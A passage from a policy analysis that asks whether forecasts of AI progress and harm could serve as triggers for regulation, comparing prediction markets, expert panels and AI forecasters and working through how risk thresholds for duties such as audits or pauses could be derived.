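Respondents' worst forecast was for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion by the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even the faster growth rates respondents mentioned would have led to only about $19 billion from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

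### The Millennium Prize problems

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. In LEAP's first surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd, who generally expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

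In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, according to Alexander. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

One such surprise counts against the forecasters compared with anyone who was less sure, though it doesn't prove bad judgment. Someone who had said 50% gave the result ten times the probability the forecasters did. Forecasters had also been surprised in the same direction by results on MATH, the olympiad and FrontierMath, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

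Forecasters have sometimes been right to predict that AI would not reach a milestone. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users whether this would happen before July 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. But forecasters who keep predicting that nothing will happen build up a good record until something does, which is when regulation tied to their forecasts would depend on their accuracy.

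The wording of a question can also delay its answer. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI system to operate independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Some of that delay allowed for journal publication, which can take years. A legal trigger with a similar requirement would also have been delayed until a journal published the proof.

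Earlier AI Impacts surveys have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) reviewed forecasts for 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of 352 researchers and judged them "just right" overall. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If regulation is tied to a forecast, a shift that large can trigger it even when the danger has changed little.

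Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail on it, although some experts he spoke to disagree that there is a problem. Success on general questions doesn't show that a forecaster will be accurate about AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference between professional forecasters and the best AI forecasting systems on general questions in summer 2026. Both kinds of forecaster have nonetheless underestimated AI.

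### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some well-known forecasts erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems automating AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario places 12 months away would take about 18 months.

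The authors graded their own work, and their result depends on the method of averaging. Progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when each category of prediction had equal weight, and 75% to 84% when they averaged over individual predictions. The top score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. Todd puts the overall pace at 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, even though it described the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. A regulatory trigger based on such a scenario would have taken effect too early, in most cases by months.

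Leaders of AI companies also predicted progress somewhat too early. Todd suggests that their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if given six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. Of five famous predictions due by September 2026, it counts only the olympiad gold medal as correct. The misses include predictions that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by then. However, the site chooses the most prominent predictions, which are not a fair sample, and it counts a prediction as missed even if it comes true a year late.

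Predictions of economic upheaval have so far overestimated the pace of change the most. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, more slowly than its past trend. By October 2026 AI had caused no large change in overall GDP or employment, as most forecasters had expected. Amodei's period runs until 2030, so this is an interim result.

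Another objection is that benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and that forecasters who underestimated benchmark results were closer to the truth about useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models on September 1, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. The gap grew between June and October.

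Naam acknowledges that the index behind the estimates may not be the best one, that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be well ahead. The mathematical results are also hard to reconcile with Naam's account, because mathematicians had failed to solve those problems for decades and no benchmark designer had simplified them. Naam's data mean that a trigger based on even a perfectly accurate benchmark forecast could impose a duty before the models were dangerous in practice.

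### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's work on biology comes closest to testing forecasts of AI harm. In its first study, described earlier, the median expert estimated epidemic risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test. AI did so about five years or more before most of the experts expected. This was one of 13 capabilities in the study, and AI had probably reached a second one too.

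By the experts' reasoning, the annual risk should then have been close to 1.5%. At 0.3%, a 1% threshold for regulation would not have been met, only because the experts were wrong about how soon AI would pass a test.

When the institute surveyed 77 different forecasters later in 2025, however, their median was again 0.3% for a very similar event, defined slightly more broadly to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These forecasters may have thought that the test mattered less than the first group had assumed. A regulator who had relied on the first group's conditional forecast would have expected a fivefold rise, which did not appear in the second group's forecast.

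The medians also don't show how much forecasters disagreed. Parry and colleagues report that the middle half of the second group's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If a duty applied at a threshold of 0.5%, the median would not have triggered it, even though at least a quarter of the group put the risk at 1% or more.

This second group also made the forecasts mentioned earlier, which overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory trial. Superforecasters expected 16% of the novices with AI to succeed and virologists expected 40%, but only 5.2% did. The superforecasters were closer than the experts, the reverse of what happened on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, though the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. The 15 most accurate forecasters also gave a lower estimate of epidemic risk, 0.18%, and reduced it to 0.10%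 after they saw the results.

Forecasters thus underestimated the chance that OpenAI would rate its models' biological risk as high, and then expected too much of AI in a laboratory trial. Both questions are reasonable indicators of the same danger, so whether forecasters seemed too relaxed or too worried would have depended on which one a drafter picked.

### When a trigger would have acted

Suppose a law passed in summer 2025 had required an outside audit as soon as forecasters expected AI to score at least 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most LEAP members expected a score below 32%, so the law would not have required an audit. AI passed 50% in 2026, so a rule based on the actual score would have required the audit sooner. Forecast triggers based on hard coding problems, long software tasks or company revenue would probably have been late as well.

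A trigger tied to one-year forecasts might have been roughly on time when forecasters had recent scores to start from. The AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, and most of its other benchmark forecasts were close enough for a rule that only required an audit.

An inaccurate forecast can still be good enough to trigger a rule. The 30% chance for OpenAI's biological risk rating was too low, but a rule with a 10% threshold would have been triggered up to a year before the rating changed. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem would not have triggered the same rule. A regulator could lower a threshold to allow for forecasts that are too low, but the climate forecasts and the laboratory trial show that the bias doesn't always run in that direction.

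Triggers based on large job losses or a jump in GDP would correctly not have fired if they had used the median expert's forecasts. If they had used company leaders' predictions, the duty might have begun when nothing yet justified it.

Forecasts of harm itself have almost no track record. In mid-2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP asked for forecasts of AI catastrophes, smaller AI incidents and losses from cybercrime, and most of them will take years to score. Under the example rule, forecasters must judge whether AI will become capable enough to make a large attack possible and whether someone will then carry one out. If they put the first at 40% and the second at 10%, the risk is 4%, just below a 5% threshold. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's abilities, so perhaps the first number should be 80%, which would double the risk to 8% and trigger the duty.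 The benchmark record helps to correct only this first number, though. If ability turns into harm less easily than forecasters assume, as it did in the laboratory trial, the second number might be 5%, and the risk would be 4% again.

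## Choosing between markets, expert panels and AI forecasters

The example rule still needs a source for its probability. Markets, panels and AI forecasters all do well on everyday questions that resolve within a few months. But a trigger needs good forecasts of an event that probably won't happen in the next year, and the three differ much more on questions like that.

### Why markets struggle with rare and distant events

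Markets have a strong record on ordinary questions. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) cites a comparison in which the Iowa Electronic Market, a small exchange for election bets, was more accurate than major opinion polls 451 times out of 596. Prices also respond to news without anyone having to convene a meeting. When the 2026 Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the forecast chance of a US recession that year rose from about 25% to 35% (Asterisk 2026).

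But a market needs people who want to trade. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, and they attracted an average of only $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would reach a level that the Omicron wave then exceeded. Asterisk concludes that a story attracts enough traders only once it is big news, so markets help to monitor known risks but not to detect new ones. This limits their use as regulatory triggers, which are supposed to act before the danger is big news.

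Caution also keeps people from trading. As Hanson explains, one trader's gain is another's loss, so an offer to bet suggests that the other side may know something. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased model break into power-grid software. Outsiders who know they lack this information would be foolish to bet against the engineer, so no one trades and the price doesn't change.

Interest rates can also keep the price of an unlikely event above its true probability. Suppose that a bank deposit pays 4% a year, the exchange pays no interest, and the true chance of the attack within a year is 1%. A contract that pays $1 if there is no attack is then worth 99 cents on average in a year's time, or about 95.2 cents today. Traders who could use the bank instead should not pay more than that, so they have no reason to push the price of the opposite contract below 4.8 cents. At that price, a regulator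 would read the risk as 4.8%, just under a 5% threshold, when it was really 1%. If the same 1% risk covered five years, the price could stay as high as 18.6 cents. An exchange can remove most of this bias by paying interest on the money it holds.

Bettors also tend to overpay for long shots, as economists have documented for decades in horse racing. The risk of not being able to collect would lower the price of a contract on a great catastrophe, because a winning contract is worthless if the exchange, the banks or the trader doesn't survive. If traders think a disaster has a 4% chance of happening, but that they could collect and spend their winnings in only half of such cases, they should pay 2 cents for a contract that pays $1. They should pay nothing for a contract on human extinction. This problem matters little for the attack in the example rule, which would leave the exchange standing.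 Because some biases raise the price and others lower it, a regulator can't fix a market's small probabilities with a standard correction.

### Paying for a market

A sponsor can solve the shortage of trading partners by funding an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Hanson's version uses a logarithmic scoring rule. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give its price formula, which for a yes-or-no question is

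price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trade costs the amount by which it raises b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where y and n are the numbers of $1 Yes and No contracts that traders hold, and b is a liquidity parameter that the sponsor chooses. When nobody holds any contracts, the price of Yes is 50%. If someone then buys 10,000 Yes contracts, the price rises to 52.5% if b is 100,000 and to 73% if b is 10,000.

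The sponsor can lose at most b · ln 2, or about $69,300 when b is 100,000. This happens if traders buy contracts on the correct outcome until its price is practically 100%, because they will have paid b · ln 2 less than those contracts pay out.

Opening at 50% wastes money when the event is rare, though. The first trader to push the price down to 5% would make $64,200 if no attack occurred, so the sponsor would spend nearly the whole subsidy to learn that a huge blackout is unlikely. Hanson advises sponsors to open at their own best guess. With an opening price of 3%, the expected loss is at most about $13,500 if that guess is sound. But the worst loss rises to $351,000, which the sponsor would lose if traders foresaw an actual attack.

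Even then, traders would earn little for the information a regulator wants most. A trader whose research shows that the risk is 6% instead of 3% can expect to make about $1,200 by correcting the price, which wouldn't pay for much research. Raising that to $120,000 would take a b of 10 million and expose the sponsor to a loss of $35 million. Chen and Pennock describe another market maker that offers more liquidity near 0% and 100% for the same maximum loss, but they prove that no market maker can do so at every price. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats b as what the sponsor pays for knowledge that then becomes public. Few private firms will pay for information that everyone else gets free, so a market for the example rule would probably need public money.

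The economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh are more hopeful about private money. In Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, they propose that AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropists fund markets on AI capabilities and on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. The sponsor could put its own capital on both sides of each contract, or pay traders who narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, which Polymarket already allows. They don't know how much money this would take and would like to find out by experiment.

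They also say a good contract needs an outcome anyone can check, a data series that will keep going, a quantity too large for a trader to manipulate, and enough public interest. A question about what AI "caused" fails the first requirement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. The example rule's event has the same problem, so a market would work better for the second forecast, which covers large cyberattacks of any kind. Using AI labs as sponsors would be awkward for a regulator, because the companies bound by the rule would be paying for the forecast. One reader of the proposal warned that a few sponsors with similar views could produce a confident price that adds no new information.

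### Choosing and combining a panel

A panel works without traders, but someone has to pick its members. Forecasting records are an incomplete guide, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk. For the example rule, half the seats could go to people with strong records and half to specialists in power systems, hospitals and AI security. The regulator should choose members before learning their risk estimates, because otherwise it could determine the panel's forecast by choosing who sits on it.

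The regulator must then combine their forecasts into one number. The five-member panel described at the start gave answers of 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 40%, with a median of 4% and a mean of 11.4%. A third method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The five members' log-odds are −4.60, −3.89, −3.18, −2.20 and −0.41, and their mean of −2.85 converts back to 5.4%. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. This makes sense for rare events, where doubling the risk matters a lot.

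Some forecasters then extremize the result by pushing it away from 50%, usually by multiplying the log-odds by a number above 1. The argument is that each member has only part of the evidence and is cautious as a result, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its average member. If ten people each have a different reason to think an event unlikely, then together they have ten reasons. If all ten have read the same report, they have one, and extremizing counts it repeatedly. With a multiplier of 1.5, the results for the five-member panel are:

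| Method | Result | After extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Mean of log-odds | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Mean of probabilities | 11.4% | 4.4% |

At a 5% threshold, both means would trigger the duty before extremizing, and neither would afterwards. Extremizing has improved accuracy on geopolitical questions, where researchers could use hundreds of outcomes to choose the multiplier. A panel on AI attacks has no such data, and the adjustment always lowers estimates of small risks, so the example rule should leave it out.

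Mathematics won't settle the choice among the other methods, because Hanson cites a proof that two seemingly modest requirements conflict. The first is that if every member considers two events unrelated, they should stay unrelated in the combined forecast. The second is that the combined forecast should be the same whether members learn a piece of news before or after someone combines their answers. The only methods that meet both requirements copy one member's forecast.

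The mean is the right choice if one member has the correct view of the danger and nobody can tell which. But it gives a single alarmed member great influence, and averaging log-odds gives a single dismissive member great influence too. If the member who said 1% had said 0.001%, the log-odds result would have fallen from 5.4% to 1.4%, while the median would have stayed at 4%. A duty that costs companies millions shouldn't depend on one person's choice between two tiny numbers, so the example rule uses the median. The regulator should still publish the mean, because a mean far above the median shows that a minority of members is much more worried than the rest.

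### Rewarding forecasts that resolve late or never

Under the example rule, panel members could wait up to 18 months for their scores, with 12 months for the forecast window and six for the board's ruling. A regulator can make up for the delay by holding the prize money in an account that earns interest.

The scoring rule matters more, because the Brier score penalizes errors about rare events so lightly. Its average penalty is the same for answering 1% when the right answer is 5% as for answering 46% when the right answer is 50%. A logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalizes the first mistake about 13 times as much as the second, which is much closer to how a regulator would weigh them.

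Some forecasts can never be checked, such as the forecast of what would happen without the duty once the duty has started, and nobody could pay prizes after human extinction. Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, rewards each forecaster for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. If forecasters expect the other group to think hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same. Another option is to pay each year's panel for predicting the next panel's forecast of the same event, so that only the last panel has to wait for the outcome.

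Both methods pay forecasters for agreeing with each other. A member who has private evidence that the risk is 10%, but expects the other group to say 3%, earns most by answering 3%. Forecasters who all make the same mistake still get paid. These methods encourage careful work on evidence that all forecasters can see, but they discourage warnings from a single forecaster, which matter most for a trigger.

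### How good AI forecasters have become

An AI forecaster is usually a language model combined with a research process. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters out stale or irrelevant results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with people on 200 questions in 2024. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, while the best model had 0.122, about the same as the general public. By July 2026 several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters were not significantly more accurate than Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or those of xAI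 and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system also became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The results through spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer result comes from Wilson.

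| Season | AI team's score | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No (one-sided p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been the better forecaster. The professionals won 64% of the questions, but the AI team's wins were often by larger margins. The AI team did better than the professionals on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no questions like the one in the example rule, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

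Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares today's AI with superforecasters' answers from 2024, using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes this and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone, though Karger and colleagues let them discuss their forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine-day exercise. FutureEval avoids the problem of old data because its professionals forecast at the same time as the AI systems, and its results also now show the two sides are close.

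A more serious objection is that AI forecasters may be copying the markets. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. A regulator can't use such a system as a check on a market, and the system may forecast badly where no market exists.

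Experiments suggest that AI forecasters have a similar weakness in how they use news. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a small forecasting model that was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles it had retrieved mentioned the correct answer, and only about 30% of the time when they didn't. Larger systems may do better, but no article will give the date of an unprecedented attack in advance. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that adding news made models more accurate in some fields and less accurate in others. Accuracy fell partly because the models gave rumors too much weight or strayed from the question's definitions. Straying from the definitions could change the answer to a question as carefully defined as the example rule's.

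Evidence is also lacking on long-range forecasts. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted early in 2026 that ForecastBench's longer-range questions had not yet resolved.

Regulators need conditional questions to compare a world with the duty to one without it, and these questions seem to be harder for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found this, as mentioned earlier, and an older result from Karger and colleagues fits with it. They asked models for the probability that two events would both happen, that neither would, or that only one would. The best model's Brier score was 0.130, against an estimated 0.076 for superforecasters, a gap twice as large as on single questions. An error in a joint probability grows when it is used to calculate a conditional one. If a new duty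 has a 20% chance of starting and the chance of both the duty and an attack is 1%, the risk of an attack given the duty is 5%. A model that puts the joint chance at 2% would put that risk at 10%, so an error of one percentage point becomes an error of five.

However, those were 2024 models, and the superforecasters never answered the combined questions. Karger and colleagues calculated the superforecasters' scores on those questions by treating the paired events as independent, which probably made them look worse than they were. Alexander lists conditional forecasting first among the open problems for AI forecasters, and no published test shows how well the 2026 systems do it.

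### Which source for which question

| | Market | Expert panel | AI forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A subsidy, large for rare events | Thousands of dollars per round | Low once someone has built it |
| Speed | Continuous | Weeks | Under an hour |
| Openness | Public price, no reasons | Can publish forecasts and reasons | Can publish its reasoning, which may not be what produced the number |
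| Horizon | Months, unless the exchange pays interest | Any, but hard to reward | Tested mostly on months |
| Rare events | Biased in both directions | Little evidence of accuracy | Little evidence of accuracy |

AI forecasters are the best first choice for frequent events with official data, such as job losses in an occupation or the monthly number of reported cyberattacks. They are cheap, and the regulator would soon find out if they were wrong. If a prediction market on the same question is heavily traded, its price is a useful second forecast.

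For the rare attack in the example rule, a panel's median should trigger the duty. The evidence that panels are more accurate here is weak, but their members can explain their reasons in public and answer a company's objections. The panel's main disadvantage is that it is slow, and an AI forecaster can help with that. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that one can do a week of a skilled person's research in half an hour. Under the example rule, the panel would answer every quarter, and an AI forecaster would answer the same question daily. If the AI forecast doubled after the panel's last answer, the panel would have two weeks to answer again.

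The panel should also forecast what a duty would change, with AI forecasters working through the many combinations of circumstances. A market can't answer these questions, for the reasons given earlier. For a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to collect on a bet, a regulator has only panels and AI forecasters. Nobody will ever check the accuracy of those forecasts, so they aren't enough to justify a pause.

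Markets, expert panels and AI forecasters probably make highly correlated errors, which limits the benefit of averaging their forecasts. AI forecasters read market prices, top human forecasters use AI for research, and companies have been putting AI forecasters into prediction markets since 2024. Human and AI forecasters also made the same mistake about the Millennium Prize problems. If the three sources' errors were independent and equally large, averaging them would reduce the typical error by 42% compared with a single forecast. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 7%, and adding more sources with the same correlation could not bring it above 11%.

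Adding weaker sources can make a forecast worse. In summer 2026 the ten best AI systems in FutureEval scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08. A regulator could measure how much the sources' errors overlap on the smaller, more frequent attacks and drop any source that doesn't improve the combined forecast. Panel members should also submit their first answers before they see the AI forecast or a market price, because otherwise the regulator may be paying for a panel that only repeats the other forecasts.

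## Setting the threshold and what follows when it is crossed

The example rule needs a threshold for the panel's median. The 5% in earlier examples was a placeholder, and the real figure should depend on what the duty costs and how much harm it prevents.

### Deriving the threshold

Let C be the cost of the duty, L the loss if the attack happens, and e the share of the risk that the duty removes. If the probability of an attack is p, the duty prevents an expected loss of p × e × L. That is worth the cost when

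p > C / (e × L)

Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, C/L, which assumes that protection always works. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces C/L to papers from 1952 and 1977.

Suppose the duty in the example rule requires frontier developers to offer their models' hacking abilities only to vetted customers for a year and to pay for outside security audits. If this costs $2 billion, including what customers lose, and removes 40% of the risk of an attack that would do $50 billion of damage, the threshold is 2 / (0.4 × 50), or 10%.

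All three numbers are invented, and e would be the hardest to estimate for a real law. Conditional forecasts can give a rough estimate of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity experts thought that safeguards would cut one epidemic risk from 1.25% a year to 0.4%, which implies an e of 0.68. With that value, the example's threshold would be 5.9%, and with an e of 0.1 it would be 40%. But such forecasts may overstate what the safeguards themselves achieve.

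A false alarm can also add costs beyond that of the action itself. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2014) proposed releasing disaster aid in response to weather forecasts and included a separate cost for false alarms, since aid workers may have to return supplies to storage and people may trust the next warning less. If a false alarm added $0.5 billion to the cost of the example rule, the threshold would rise to 12.2%.

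### When the loss is uncertain or enormous

If L is uncertain, the formula uses its average. Suppose the damage is equally likely to be $10 billion or $90 billion. The average is still $50 billion, so the threshold remains 10%. Calculating a threshold for each case (50% and 5.6%) and averaging the two would wrongly give 28%.

A small chance of a much larger loss can lower the threshold considerably. If there is a 5% chance that the attack sets off a $1 trillion disaster, the average damage is $97.5 billion and the threshold falls to 5.1%. A legislator who cares only about the worst case could use the $1 trillion figure alone, which gives a threshold of 0.5%. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) derives both kinds of threshold and finds that they have the same form, except that one uses average costs and the other gives more weight to the worst cases. The choice between them depends on how cautious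 the law should be, which forecasters can't settle.

The formula stops being useful for human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to cut an immediate extinction risk from 10% to zero. With losses on that scale, the threshold for almost any duty is tiny. If a pause costs $200 billion and halves the risk, and the loss L is $1 quadrillion, the threshold is 0.04%. No forecaster has shown they can tell 0.04% from 0.4%, so whether the pause applied would depend mostly on noise in the forecasts.

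One alternative is to work backward from what seems achievable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, suggests, as an example, capping existential risk at 1% per company per month, as measured by a weighted average of outside assessors' estimates. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a 42% chance of catastrophe. The group acknowledges that the risk would remain high. It estimates a 75% chance of an AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, and thinks the US could reduce this to around 40% while staying ahead of China.

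Other industries have far lower limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Engineers can estimate such risks from data on valves and pumps, but a panel forecasting AI attacks has no comparable data. AI companies' own policies are little help either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI's policy 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance, because the policy refers to a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage without saying what probability counts as trivial.

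### Why a pause needs a different threshold

Duties that cost more need a higher probability to justify them, unless they also remove much more of the risk. With $50 billion of damage, three possible duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the next milder duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and test results | $20 million | 2% | 2% | – |
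| Restrict hacking abilities and pay for audits | $2 billion | 40% | 10% | 10.4% |
| Pause frontier development | $30 billion | 80% | 75% | 140% |

The last column matters most because a regulator who can impose restrictions should ask what a pause would add to them. Here a pause adds $28 billion of cost and prevents at most another $20 billion of damage, so it wouldn't be justified even if an attack were certain. If the damage were $1 trillion, a pause would be worthwhile when the probability of an attack was above 7%. A pause therefore belongs in a rule about a much worse event than this blackout.

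A pause also reduces risk only if people use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines a monthly cap like the AI Futures Project's with a 12-month limit on any delay, since a rival might catch up after that. In this scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research. A lab that put all its computing power into such research would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available to bring the danger down to the cap. If the research were half as productive as assumed, the lab would need more than 34 months, so no policy could meet both limits. Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Any estimate of e for a pause is therefore little more than a guess.

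### When a release can't be undone

A regulator can often wait and learn more before deciding, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and would bring $5 billion of benefits if it is safe and do $40 billion of damage if it isn't. Releasing it now is worth $0.5 billion on average. If three months of testing would show whether it is safe, at a cost of $0.3 billion in delay, waiting is worth $4.2 billion on average. Testing first is the better choice even though immediate release passes a cost-benefit test, because nobody can recall a model once it has spread.

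*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this choice in general. In its model, a firm learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding it and by waiting, but can't reverse an expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit, a cap that the regulator moves as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result across everything the firm might know or want. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows that rules without hard limits can do arbitrarily badly, because a firm may stay just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop.

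Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later. This matters for a trigger because developers won't prepare for a duty they expect the regulator to abandon.

These results favor a limit that moves with the evidence over a permanent ban, and a forecast is one way to summarize the evidence. But they don't give a number for the limit, and they assume that the regulator can work out the best path from what it knows. A single all-or-nothing threshold is also much cruder than a speed limit, and several tiers of duties come closer to one.

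Many industries already use two risk thresholds, according to Koessler and colleagues. An activity can't go ahead if its risk is above the upper threshold. If the risk is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A British pilot of rainfall alerts used three thresholds, at probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%, so that emergency services could match their response to the danger. The example rule has two, with reporting required at 2% and restrictions at 10%.

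### Correcting for biased forecasters

So far the forecast has been taken at face value, which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) defines as comparing it with the cost-loss ratio without using information about its reliability. But forecasters have often underestimated AI. Suppose that when the panel gives an attack a 4% chance, attacks happen 10% of the time. The duty becomes worthwhile at a true risk of 10%, so it must start when the panel's forecast reaches 4%. If the law kept the threshold at 10%, the duty would start only once the true risk was about 23%, assuming the panel understates the odds by the same factor at every level.

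The regulator first has to find out that a forecast of 4% corresponds to an actual probability of 10%. Suppose the evidence is 50 resolved forecasts of 4%, five of which came true. That is a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%, so the right threshold for the stated forecast could be anywhere from under 2% to about 12%. With 500 forecasts, 50 of which came true, the interval would narrow to between 7.5% and 13%, but a panel that answers once a quarter would take 125 years to make that many. Even then, the interval would be too narrow, because each forecast covers 12 months and a single attack can make four quarterly forecasts in a row come true.

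A partial correction is safer. The regulator might treat its starting assumption, that 4% means 4%, as if it came from 100 earlier cases with four attacks. Adding the real record of five attacks in 50 cases gives nine in 150, or 6%, and lowers the threshold for the panel's stated forecast from 10% to 6.8%. The choice of 100 is a judgment, so the regulator should make it before seeing the record. Forecasts of smaller attacks would supply more cases, but the panel's bias on those might not carry over to large ones. The panel's forecasts might also be too high, as forecasts about the laboratory trial were. The example rule therefore keeps the threshold at 10% until the panel has a record of its own.

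### False alarms and misses

Imagine 1,000 years of well-calibrated forecasts. The panel says 1% in 500 of those years, 4% in 250, 8% in 150, 15% in 80 and 40% in 20. Without the duty, 47 of the years would bring an attack. Three thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Years with the duty | False alarms | Attacks preceded by the duty | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 218 | 32 | 15 | $2,210 billion |
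| 10% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 27 | $2,150 billion |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 39 | $2,230 billion |

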